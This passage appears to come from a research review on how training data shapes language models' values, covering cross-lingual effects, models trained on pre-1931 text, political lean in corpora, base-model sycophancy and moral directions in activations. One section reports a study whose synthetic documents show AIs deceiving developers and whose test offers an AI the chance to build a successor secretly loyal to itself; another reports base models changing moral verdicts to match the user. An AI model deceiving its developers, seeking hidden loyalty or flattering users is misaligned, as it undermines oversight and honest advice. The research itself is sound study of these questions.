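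Someone who asks for business advice in Hindi may therefore get an answer that assumes Indian circumstances. That is often useful, and it makes it less plausible that models simply apply English values in every language. But the judge could choose only from broad categories such as "African" or "English/Western", and recognising local details is different from measuring values, since an answer can, for example, mention an Indian bank and still give typically American advice about debt.

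The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also of lower quality. To check whether the judge just preferred English, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi ones into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. Jain and Chopra suggest that the link between language and culture depends on how much text about a culture the corpus contains in each language, but they didn't vary the corpus to test this. Post-training also matters. Two of the models came from the same Mistral model, and the one fine-tuned for Indian users did better in Hindi.

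### What a second language changes in the first

Languages in one corpus may also influence each other. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this by training 40 small models with 310 million weights each. Some learned only English, and others English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. All had the same design, tokenizer and training procedure.

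A network represents a word in context as a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The researchers used pairs of opposites, such as red and white, to define directions in that space. They could then measure, for example, whether "wedding dress" was closer to the red end or the white end. The method had four steps:

1. Take an English-only model and a bilingual one, and rotate one set of points so that 3,000 common English words line up as well as possible.
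2. Locate 1,000 other English concepts along 50 such directions in each model.
3. Average the distance between the two models' positions.
4. Subtract the average distance between English-only models that differ only in their random starting point.

The last step is necessary because no two training runs produce exactly the same network. A bilingual model also gets either less English or more total training than its English-only partner, so the researchers ran one comparison with equal amounts of English and another with equal amounts of training. They repeated both with separate sets of English documents. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual and English-only models differed more from each other than two English-only models typically do.

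Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is causal evidence that a second language can change how a network represents English concepts. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language. But the models are tiny, and each bilingual condition had only one training run. Mukherjee and colleagues examined only the networks' internal representations, so they don't know whether a bilingual model would write differently about weddings. Differences in grammar, word meaning or subject matter could all contribute to the effect. Experiments within one language, such as those using older text, avoid some of these complications.

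### More English, but whose values?

The most direct test of whether training on English spreads its speakers' values would be to vary the share of English and compare the models' answers in other languages. Foroutan and colleagues trained models that would suit this test, using 30 languages and raising the share of English in steps from zero to the whole corpus.

When the researchers held the corpus at 100 billion tokens, predictions in the other languages were stable until English made up about 40 percent of it, then got worse as those languages lost text. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens in the other languages and added English, even a 60 percent share of English did no harm. They conclude that more English need not hurt other languages as long as those languages have enough text of their own.

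This conclusion is only about performance. Foroutan and colleagues measured loss and scores on tests of reading, common sense and school knowledge, and they didn't fine-tune the models into assistants. A stable loss doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. In their temperature-sampling experiments, two models trained on English and 25 other languages had almost the same loss on English text (2.678 and 2.675), but one scored 50.1 percent on English tests and the other 43.2 percent. The opinions that models express could also differ when their losses are nearly the same.

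So a model trained on a corpus that is 60 percent English might predict Turkish text as well as one trained on 10 percent English, but give more American answers to questions asked in Turkish about divorce or religion. It might also still give answers typical of Turkish speakers, if the Turkish text in the corpus is enough to determine them. The measurements are compatible with both possibilities. To find out which happens, someone would have to give the models identical post-training and compare their answers with those of Turkish speakers.

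## Experiments that change the data and keep the objective

Chatbots usually differ in size, architecture, post-training and training text, any of which could explain why two of them disagree on a moral question. In a controlled experiment, researchers train two models with the same size, architecture, loss function and amount of computation, and vary only the text. If one model then gives answers in favor of spanking children and the other gives answers against it, the loss function can't explain the disagreement.

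Even when only the data is changed, chance could explain a difference between two models, since two runs on the same text never produce quite the same model. Repeating every run would show how large these differences are, but each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced AI chip. Researchers therefore often train only one model per corpus, and a difference of a few points between two such models is weak evidence that the data had an effect.

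### Models trained on old books and newspapers

The most drastic way to change the data is to replace all of it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) pretrained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a filtered collection of modern web pages.

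The twins perform similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. The old-text model, talkie, does worse on tests of knowledge, although leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. Scanning errors probably explain part of the rest. In separate experiments, models trained on conventionally scanned old texts learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. The twins' training texts therefore differ in transcription quality and subject matter as well as in their authors' values.

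In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared how well the twins predict what people wrote between 1831 and 1930. One question is how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would describe the colonial official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's real answer credits Indians with taking the lead. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report that credits Macaulay. A model gets the question right if it gives the real answer the highest probability.

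Talkie's base model answered 25 percent of these questions correctly, and its web-trained twin answered 14 percent. On filling gaps in old texts, they scored 40 and 18 percent. This is controlled evidence that the corpus changes which statements a model treats as probable, as the loss formula implies. But Underwood and colleagues point out that style can determine the answers, since a modern model may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer just because its wording is modern. So the results don't show how much the two models' values differ.

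### What talkie approves of

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, collected moral verdicts from talkie for a study of how people today see the past. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. The model completed each sentence with a one-word judgement and then gave a reason. The researchers repeated this 25 times per sentence and generally used the side that appeared most often in the answers.

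GPT-5.5, a current model from OpenAI, and talkie took opposite sides on ten of the twelve subjects tested, which included contraception, the death penalty, premarital sex and women in high political office. For example, talkie called interracial marriage unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The figure of ten out of twelve overstates how often the models would disagree about morality in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects. In 94 of 300 trial answers, GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side by judging the question rather than the act, so the researchers restricted it to two verdicts. On euthanasia and spanking, talkie's own answers were split.

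It is also unclear how well talkie's verdicts represent the people of its time. Yakura and colleagues compared the verdicts on eight of the subjects with the earliest available Gallup polls, and five matched the majority view. Those polls came after 1930, and the people who answered them may have differed from the people who wrote books and newspapers.

The main weakness here is that GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, design and post-training as well as in its corpus. Yakura and colleagues recommend talkie's web-trained twin as a closer comparison but did not test it. The verdicts are what one would expect if a corpus shapes a model's moral views, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus.

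### Later text and a modern judge

The filter for anachronisms missed some text from after 1930 in talkie's corpus, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, for example. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced one way this can happen in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them from Harvard Library's books. The collection dates some journals by the year they began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter. As a result, their model had some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

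Luo and colleagues asked several such models about events after their cut-off dates. The fine-tuned talkie showed knowledge of 0.9 percent of the events, and the versions of the 1913 model showed knowledge of 0.3 to 0.6 percent. The figure for the base version of talkie was 0.3 percent, but it also recalled far fewer events from before 1931, so it may just be bad at answering questions. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after the cut-off could also leak in and would be harder to detect than facts. Their main tests measure knowledge and language skills, not moral judgments.

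Fine-tuning can also introduce modern influence. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first used examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score talkie's answers during preference training, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of websites. A modern judge that can change a model's style may also change its opinions. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by limiting their example answers to words from an old source text and common function words such as "the".

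The base model is therefore cleaner evidence than the chatbot, but Yakura and colleagues describe the model that produced the verdicts as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another. Still, leaked text and a modern judge would more likely make talkie's views modern than old-fashioned, so neither explains its disagreements with GPT-5.5 well. Both matter more for measuring exactly how far a corpus moves a model's views.

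Old prejudices can also appear directly in a base model's writing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million weights continued with the period's antisemitic stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model imitated a demographic study and invented contradictory population figures. Given the opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, and the phrase about Galicia is likely to elicit the prejudice. They show that the models can reproduce it, but not how often they do so unprompted.

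A web-trained model can also express the views of 1900, often more convincingly than talkie. When Underwood and colleagues had models write freely in the voice of a particular period and author, GPT-6 Astra scored 71 and the fine-tuned talkie scored 33, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. Training on old text seems to matter mainly for what a model says when nobody specifies a period.

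### Stories about how AI behaves

Replacing the whole corpus makes it hard to tell which part of the text caused a change. The researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* changed only text about AI. Their question was whether a model trained on many stories of treacherous machines becomes more likely to act like one. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, in four versions:

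- The standard version used the text as it was.
- The filtered version left out most discussion of AI, along with fictional machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The "misaligned" version added invented documents in which an AI behaves badly, for example by deceiving its developers. They made up about 1 percent of the tokens.
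- The "aligned" version added the same amount of text in which an AI faces similar temptations and behaves well.

The invented documents were news stories, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million of them.

To test the models, the researchers told each one that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions. In one case, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 such questions from material on AI safety. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the corpus contained invented documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no matching documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

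| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on stories of well-behaved AI reduced a model's bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. Bad choices also fell on questions without matching training documents, so the model had not merely memorised the right answer to each situation. The two sets of questions are still closely related, since a single model wrote both from the literature of one field.

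A model that guessed would score 50 percent, so the standard model's 45 percent is weak evidence that ordinary web text inclines a model to misbehave. The 51 percent after training on stories of bad AI is even closer to guessing. The low scores are more informative, because a model can't reach 9 percent without consistently preferring the good action.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers suggest this is because many of the added documents show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered data contains almost no examples of an AI in such a situation.

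### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations and the same preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the standard model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time and the aligned model did so 9 percent of the time. Post-training narrowed the gap between the two models from 36 points to 25.

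This result may understate what post-training can do. The safety examples used in post-training dealt mostly with users who make toxic or dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. More relevant examples might have closed more of the gap. The post-training also didn't include the reinforcement learning that is now common for reasoning models.

The model trained on stories of bad AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the standard one. Similarly, when Li, Chen and colleagues added 4chan posts to a corpus, toxicity became easier to suppress afterwards. But when the stories of bad AI appeared only late in training, the harm lasted through post-training. A text's effect can therefore depend on when it appears in training as well as on its share of the corpus, even though the loss formula gives every token the same weight.

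Stories of good AI also worked when they were added only in the last 1 percent of training, after midtraining. The model trained this way scored 15.2 percent after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when the stories were included throughout pretraining. With one run per version, that difference is too small to show that starting early helps. The added text lowered the post-trained models' average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

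### Moral comments from the first token

Minder and colleagues tested the timing more carefully. They started with 500 billion tokens from the mix behind Olmo 3 and used a classifier to find harmful documents. They added a short comment to each of these and to a matching amount of harmless text, about 51 million documents in total. Another language model wrote the comments in the first person, following a written set of values. These values cover six areas, listed in an earlier report by Minder, Jiao and colleagues as dignity and rights, harm and safety, honesty, relationships, wellbeing, and governance and power. The comments averaged 53 tokens each, so together they added only about half a percent to the training text.

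Each comment came after the same marker that opens the assistant's turn in a later chat, so long before post-training turned the network into an assistant, it had learned to associate the marker with someone who holds these values. This follows from the persona selection model, according to which post-training selects a character that the network already learned in pretraining.

The researchers trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the comments throughout pretraining and another on them only during midtraining. For the second model, they showed the commented documents again but computed the loss only on the comments. Both models therefore trained on the same set of tokens in a different order, so the amount of text can't explain any difference between them. The researchers also trained two comparison models without comments, and for one of these they gave the harmful documents a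 weight of zero in the loss.

After fine-tuning, all the models answered moral dilemmas in which one option was risky or deceptive. The model trained with comments from the start chose that option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Adding comments only during midtraining did not produce this improvement. However, it was enough to help the model resist users who tried to trick it into harmful answers, and it worked slightly better for this than adding comments from the start.

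These results suggest that early text matters more for how a model weighs values than for whether it refuses a request. *Alignment Pretraining* found little benefit from starting early, but it measured different choices, and its early and late versions were trained on different amounts of added text. Minder and colleagues also tested a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion weights and a fifth of the training text. On the same dilemmas, the difference from the ordinary model was only about 2 points. The effect may grow with more training, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

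The wording of the comments mattered too. In tests with the smaller model, third-person comments and plain summaries of the documents did little to make the model follow the written values. The model apparently has to learn the values as a speaker's own, and text that only discusses the same subject isn't enough.

### How pretraining and fine-tuning combine

The main scores in this study come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show how the base models would have responded. To check whether a value came from pretraining, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the written values. The model trained with comments from the start still cited those articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them. A citation is only a sign of a value, but these citations must have come from pretraining.

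The benefit on the moral dilemmas largely disappeared unless the fine-tuning answers followed the style of the comments. In their earlier report on the smaller models, Minder and colleagues found that changing the marker alone cancelled the protection against trick requests. In the full study, the style of the answers mattered more than the marker.

Minder and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. All the models received one round of supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, far less than commercial developers use, and no reinforcement learning.

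### Compassion for animals

Training a finished model a little further on chosen documents takes less computation. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to compare two ways of teaching compassion for animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that associate AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies started from the version Meta had already fine-tuned as an assistant.

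A language model then graded each copy's answers to 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and research. The copy trained on documents scored 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for the copy trained on questions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh take this as support for teaching values through documents.

But the two copies did not receive the same amount of training on the subject. When fine-tuning on questions and answers, developers usually compute the loss only on the answers, which averaged 74 tokens here. When training on documents, they compute it on every token. The first copy therefore trained on about 5.12 million relevant tokens, roughly 27 times as many as the second copy's 0.19 million. Its higher score could come from the document format, the extra training, or both. A fair comparison would need about 69,000 question-and-answer pairs, or documents cut to 1/27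 of their total length. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge the problem.

The lead also disappeared when both copies trained further on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Further examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Scores in the right-hand column rise by 11 points even though none of the further examples were about animals. So the test probably measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion, which makes all of these scores harder to interpret.

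Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used the same procedure to write documents about urban density, a subject they considered politically similar. A model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7 percent on the animal test, and one trained on the urban documents scored 44.8 percent. Because both models trained on the same kind of document, this 11-point difference is better evidence of the subject's effect than the previous comparison. The model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned.

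The documents had a larger effect when they described compassion as a trait of AI assistants than when they only argued for animal welfare. This result, the first-person comments of Minder and colleagues, and the stories in *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that a little text can have a large effect if it describes the character the model will later play. Most text in an ordinary corpus isn't about AI assistants, so it would probably change an assistant's behaviour less per token.

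### From deliberate changes to ordinary filtering

An earlier experiment used human-written text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng, Chan Young Park and colleagues continued pretraining copies of two small existing models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on news articles or Reddit posts from left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning sources. RoBERTa predicts missing words rather than the next one, but its training also rewards matching the corpus. The copies' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted toward the political leaning of their new text, though most of the shifts were small.

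The added text also affected how well the copies detected hate speech after the researchers fine-tuned them for that task. Those trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising attacks on minorities, and those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognising attacks on white people and men. As with the later experiment on Chinese state media, the text was realistic, but the researchers chose it because it was one-sided and added it at the end of training.

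A change to the training data affects a model's view on a subject by shifting the balance of text on that subject, so a small addition can have more effect than a filter that removes most of the corpus. Deduplication can discard three quarters of a crawl, and a quality classifier 90 percent of the rest, while the stories about AI that these researchers added made up 1 percent of their corpus. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a corpus deals with AI in dangerous situations, and that half of this text shows the AI behaving well. Adding 1 percent of text in which it always behaves well raises the share of good behaviour from 50 to 95 percent. Now suppose that a quality filter keeps 12 percent of the articles in favour of a strike and 10 percent of those against it. If the two sides started out equal, the share in favour rises only from 50 to about 55 percent, even though the filter has removed almost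 nine tenths of the articles.

An effect of this size would be hard to detect with one training run per corpus. It might still matter to the people whose views became less common, and the changes from many filters could add up or cancel out. Some ordinary filters change the balance much more than the one in this example. The share of African American Language in FineWeb-Edu, for instance, was about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb. The experiments with deliberate changes are a better guide to large changes like that than to a filter that treats two sides almost equally.

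Two of the comparison models are closer to ordinary practice because their developers only removed text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Minder and colleagues removed harmful documents, about 5.5 percent of the tokens, from the loss, and the model's ranking of values stayed much the same. The first filter removed text on the subject being tested, while the second removed many kinds of harmful text and the test was about something else. A filter therefore seems most likely to change a disposition when it removes much of the corpus's text about that behaviour.

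## What models show before any fine-tuning

Many of the experiments that changed the training text tested only finished assistants, because a base model doesn't reliably answer questions. To find out whether a base model already favors certain values, researchers have to sample many continuations, compare the probabilities it gives to particular words, or examine the network's internal activity.

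### One question, three measurements

Suppose researchers want to know whether a base model favours a particular strike. They could have the model continue the text "Question: Was the strike justified? Answer:" 100 times. Perhaps 40 continuations answer yes, 20 answer no, and 40 give neither answer. The researchers would find two-to-one support for the strike if they counted only the yes and no answers, but only 40 percent support if they counted all 100 continuations.

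Base models often give unusable answers. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had people and eleven language models rate short descriptions, for example by judging whether a worker's wage was fair. At most 0.8 percent of people's answers were invalid. The base models gave invalid answers much more often than the instruction-tuned models did, and often listed several options instead of choosing one.

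The wording of the prompt can also determine the result. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentences. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". A researcher who tried only one of these openings could place the model on the left or on the right, depending on which one they chose.

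Comparing the probabilities a model gives to different next words avoids the need to sample. Suppose that after "The strike was", the model gives "justified" a probability of 0.06 and "harmful" 0.02. This three-to-one ratio may only reflect that "justified" is the more common word. If the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 after "It was", the ratio is the same, so the preference for "justified" has nothing to do with the strike.

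On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to predict a letter, and it may give some letters a higher probability whatever answers they stand for. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.70 when A means yes and 0.65 when A means no. Averaged over both orders, "yes" gets (0.70 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.525, so the high probabilities mostly reflect a bias toward the letter A. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found biases of this kind in base models. When it kept the options in a fixed order, the larger models often spread their probability almost evenly over them, regardless of how Americans had answered the same question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their base models before measuring any opinions, because the models first had to learn to answer with an option number.

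Researchers could examine a model's internal activity by training a probe to distinguish union newsletters from business pages and then applying it to "The strike was", but the probe might detect typical vocabulary instead of a stance. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) followed a small model, OLMo-2 1B, through early pretraining. A probe could soon distinguish sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted", and its accuracy levelled off at about 96 percent. When the moral meaning depended on several words together, the probe started working only after about five times as much pretraining, and its accuracy levelled off at 77 percent.

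A probe's labels can also mislead. Tam used one that separated tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress, based on the instruction-tuned Llama's internal activity. Nearly all of that model's scores for the 84 openings fell on the Republican side, even though it wrote balanced answers to all of them. The base model's scores varied far more, but Tam warns against reading them as partisan, because the probe was fitted to the instruction-tuned model.

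### Scores near the centre

Studies from 2024 and 2025 mostly placed base models closer to the political centre than their instruction-tuned versions. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) had models write news articles, and only the instruction-tuned ones showed a significant political shift. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that three base models leaned towards Joe Biden over Donald Trump, though less than their instruction-tuned versions. On neutral questions, the base models' answers were more positive about Biden by 0.127 points on a sentiment scale, compared with 0.184 for the instruction-tuned versions. On questions about the negative aspects of the two men's policies, the difference was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the instruction-tuned versions.

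Rozado found a similar result for policy advice in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*. When asked for recommendations to the European Union, the base models leaned mildly left of centre. They often gave incoherent answers both in this study and in Rozado's earlier one, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, so both estimates are noisy.

A score of zero can also have several causes. For *Only a Little to the Left*, researchers took the share of left-wing statements that a model agreed with and subtracted the share it disagreed with. They did the same for right-wing statements, then calculated:

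score = (result for right-wing statements − result for left-wing statements) / 2

A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. Models that answer at random or always take a middle position also score about zero. The researchers intended this, since they count a model as biased only if it consistently favours one side. By that definition, a model that argues passionately for the left half the time and for the right the other half is unbiased, even though a person who asks it one question gets a one-sided answer.

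### The political content of four corpora

Larger samples can reveal a weak political lean that a short questionnaire would miss. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron, Dmitry Nikolaev and colleagues compared the stances of three base models with those in their training text. They drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each corpus, excluding code and mathematics, then removed non-English text.

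Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma 4's label counted.

| Corpus | Base model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's main corpus | Olmo 3 7B | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
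| Olmo 3's midtraining corpus | Olmo 3 7B | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile, deduplicated | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. To compare these corpora with the models, the researchers looked at eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, the environment and policing. Another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed a position on each issue. If S documents support the position and O oppose it, the corpus has a stance of:

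stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, for a stance score of 0.54. 459 documents supported restricting migration and 533 opposed it, for a score of −0.07.

The models responded to 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. The researchers wrote six versions of each statement, including a negation and a reversal, paired each version with twelve instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that kept switching sides would score near zero.

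The base models' stances were weak. Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. But the pattern of their stances across issues resembled the pattern in their training corpora. Olmo 3's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with its main corpus and 0.91 with its midtraining corpus, and Falcon 2's had a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was 0.66, which was not significant, and many of Pythia's answers were invalid.

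### How much the correlation proves

Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on eight data points, one per issue. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.62 to 0.99 for Olmo 3's main corpus and 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2. A correlation also compares only the pattern across issues, so it would still be 1 if a model's stance were exactly half as strong as the corpus's on every issue. The result therefore doesn't show that the models reproduce how common each opinion is in the corpus, as a perfect model would under the loss formula. The researchers also counted documents, whereas the loss is calculated over tokens.

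A further problem is that the corpora resemble one another. The stances in Olmo 3's main corpus and in RefinedWeb correlate at 0.956. Given that figure and Olmo 3's correlation of 0.92 with its own corpus, its correlation with RefinedWeb must be at least:

0.92 × 0.956 − √(1 − 0.92²) × √(1 − 0.956²) ≈ 0.76

So Olmo 3 would match Falcon 2's corpus fairly well even though it was trained on a different one. The correlations are consistent with models absorbing the politics of their training text, but they can't show that a model follows its own corpus in particular. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the link doesn't prove causation. Experiments that changed the text, such as the one with Chinese state media, provide better causal evidence.

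The language models that labelled the documents may have political leanings of their own. On news articles that people had already labelled, the models recognised 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. They often labelled left-leaning articles as neutral, so the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents could be higher than the table suggests. They also labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. This error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, since the models labelled only about 6 percent of Olmo 3's main corpus as left- or right-leaning. But the researchers' second check, on documents from a training corpus, included no neutral ones, so that rate is unknown.

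The researchers tried to confirm the imbalance by checking which news outlets the documents came from. In Olmo 3's main corpus, 85 percent of the documents from outlets with a known lean came from left-leaning ones. This is weak confirmation, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79 percent, counted as left-leaning. They also checked only documents that the language models had already labelled left or right.

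### Why different corpora agree

The similarity between the corpora weakens the causal argument, but it is also evidence that curation was politically neutral. Different teams built the four corpora with different filters, yet all four leaned the same way on all eight issues. The average correlation between pairs was 0.96, and the lowest was 0.93. If each team's choices had a strong political effect, the corpora should differ more.

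Curation made some difference to how strong the stances were. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues consider the least curated, differed significantly from both Olmo corpora on foreign policy and free-market economics. Among documents with a political lean, 72 percent were left-leaning in the Pile and 64 percent in Olmo 3's main corpus. These differences are moderate, and filtering may explain only part of them because the corpora also come from different sources and periods.

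However, agreement between filtered corpora can't rule out a bias that all the filters share. Suppose the web were evenly balanced and every team's filters removed twice as many right-leaning documents as left-leaning ones. The corpora would all lean left and agree with one another. To test for a shared bias, researchers would have to run the same classifiers on a raw crawl and on what remains after each filtering step.

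Judging by the ratios, filtering probably isn't the main cause of the lean. The largest excess of left-leaning text is in the Pile and RefinedWeb, not in the most heavily curated corpora, where one would expect it if curation produced the lean. It seems more likely that the lean comes mostly from the English-language web, with curation adjusting its strength. The study covers only broad issues in English, so it can't show what filters do to a dialect, a small religious group or a particular strike.

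Even if the filters were politically even-handed, a model would inherit any political lean in the web text. The agreement between corpora therefore suggests that developers add few political values during curation, but it doesn't mean the base model is neutral.

### Verdicts that follow the user

A base model whose answers lean one way on average, over thousands of answers, may still change its position within a conversation. Huang and Cai (2026) tested this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 240 short moral stories and 741 model checkpoints saved at different points in training. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.

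The researchers wrote a conversation in which an assistant had already called the act either "wrong" or "acceptable". They then added a message from the user and measured the probability of each word as the assistant's next verdict. They ran every story with both initial verdicts.

At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average probability of a changed verdict was 46 percent, even when the user had made only a neutral remark. The assistant's first verdict, which was planted, therefore had little influence on its second. The model may still have had a moral view. Half of the planted verdicts were "acceptable", so a model that always condemned the peanuts would contradict the planted verdict half the time.

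The user's opinion had far more influence. In the final base model, after midtraining, the probability of "wrong" was on average 84 percentage points higher when the user called the act wrong than when the user called it acceptable. So on most of these stories, the model's verdict depended mainly on what the user had just said. This is reasonable behaviour for a predictor if the people in its corpus tend to agree with each other, but we wouldn't expect it from a model with firm values.

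How much a user's disagreement sways a model depends on the model's training history. At the end of Olmo 3's first training stage, an opposing opinion from the user made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. After the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced example instructions, the increase was 59 points. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, the increase stayed between 8 and 26 points throughout pretraining, although its corpus also contained instruction-style text.

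Which stories the user's opinion affected most also kept changing during training. After Huang and Cai allowed for verdicts that changed without pressure, the pattern in one saved copy of a model typically explained only 1 to 13 percent of the pattern in the next in the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 families. Two K2-Horizon models were more consistent during midtraining.

These results are compatible with the lean that Ceron and colleagues measured, because a base model can favour higher welfare spending on average and still argue against it whenever the preceding text seems to be by someone who would.

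### Moral distinctions inside the network

Base models have a more stable structure in their internal activity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns of moral foundations theory, a psychological account that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions:

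1. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, such as acts of cruelty for care.
2. They recorded the network's activity at the end of each scenario and averaged it for each foundation.
3. They subtracted the average activity for scenarios about other foundations or ordinary social conventions. The result is a direction in the network's internal space.
4. They measured how far the activity for new texts, in this case Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, pointed in that direction.

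In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than other posts did. Since nobody had fine-tuned these models, they must have learned the distinctions by predicting text. But the differences were often small. For every model and foundation, a randomly chosen post about the foundation scored higher than a randomly chosen other post more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and in some cases the figure was much higher. The researchers reported results from the layer of each network where the separation was greatest, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than those of a typical layer.

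Yu and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect what a model writes by steering each model along them while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers changed almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering towards loyalty, authority or sanctity also made answers more conservative, which matches the link between these concerns and conservatism in people.

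Fine-tuning changed this structure but did not create it. In Llama 3.1 8B it made care easier to separate from social conventions, while in Qwen2.5 7B it made all five foundations harder to separate. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracked similar directions in OLMo-2 1B and found that their arrangement had largely formed within the first 5,000 training steps.

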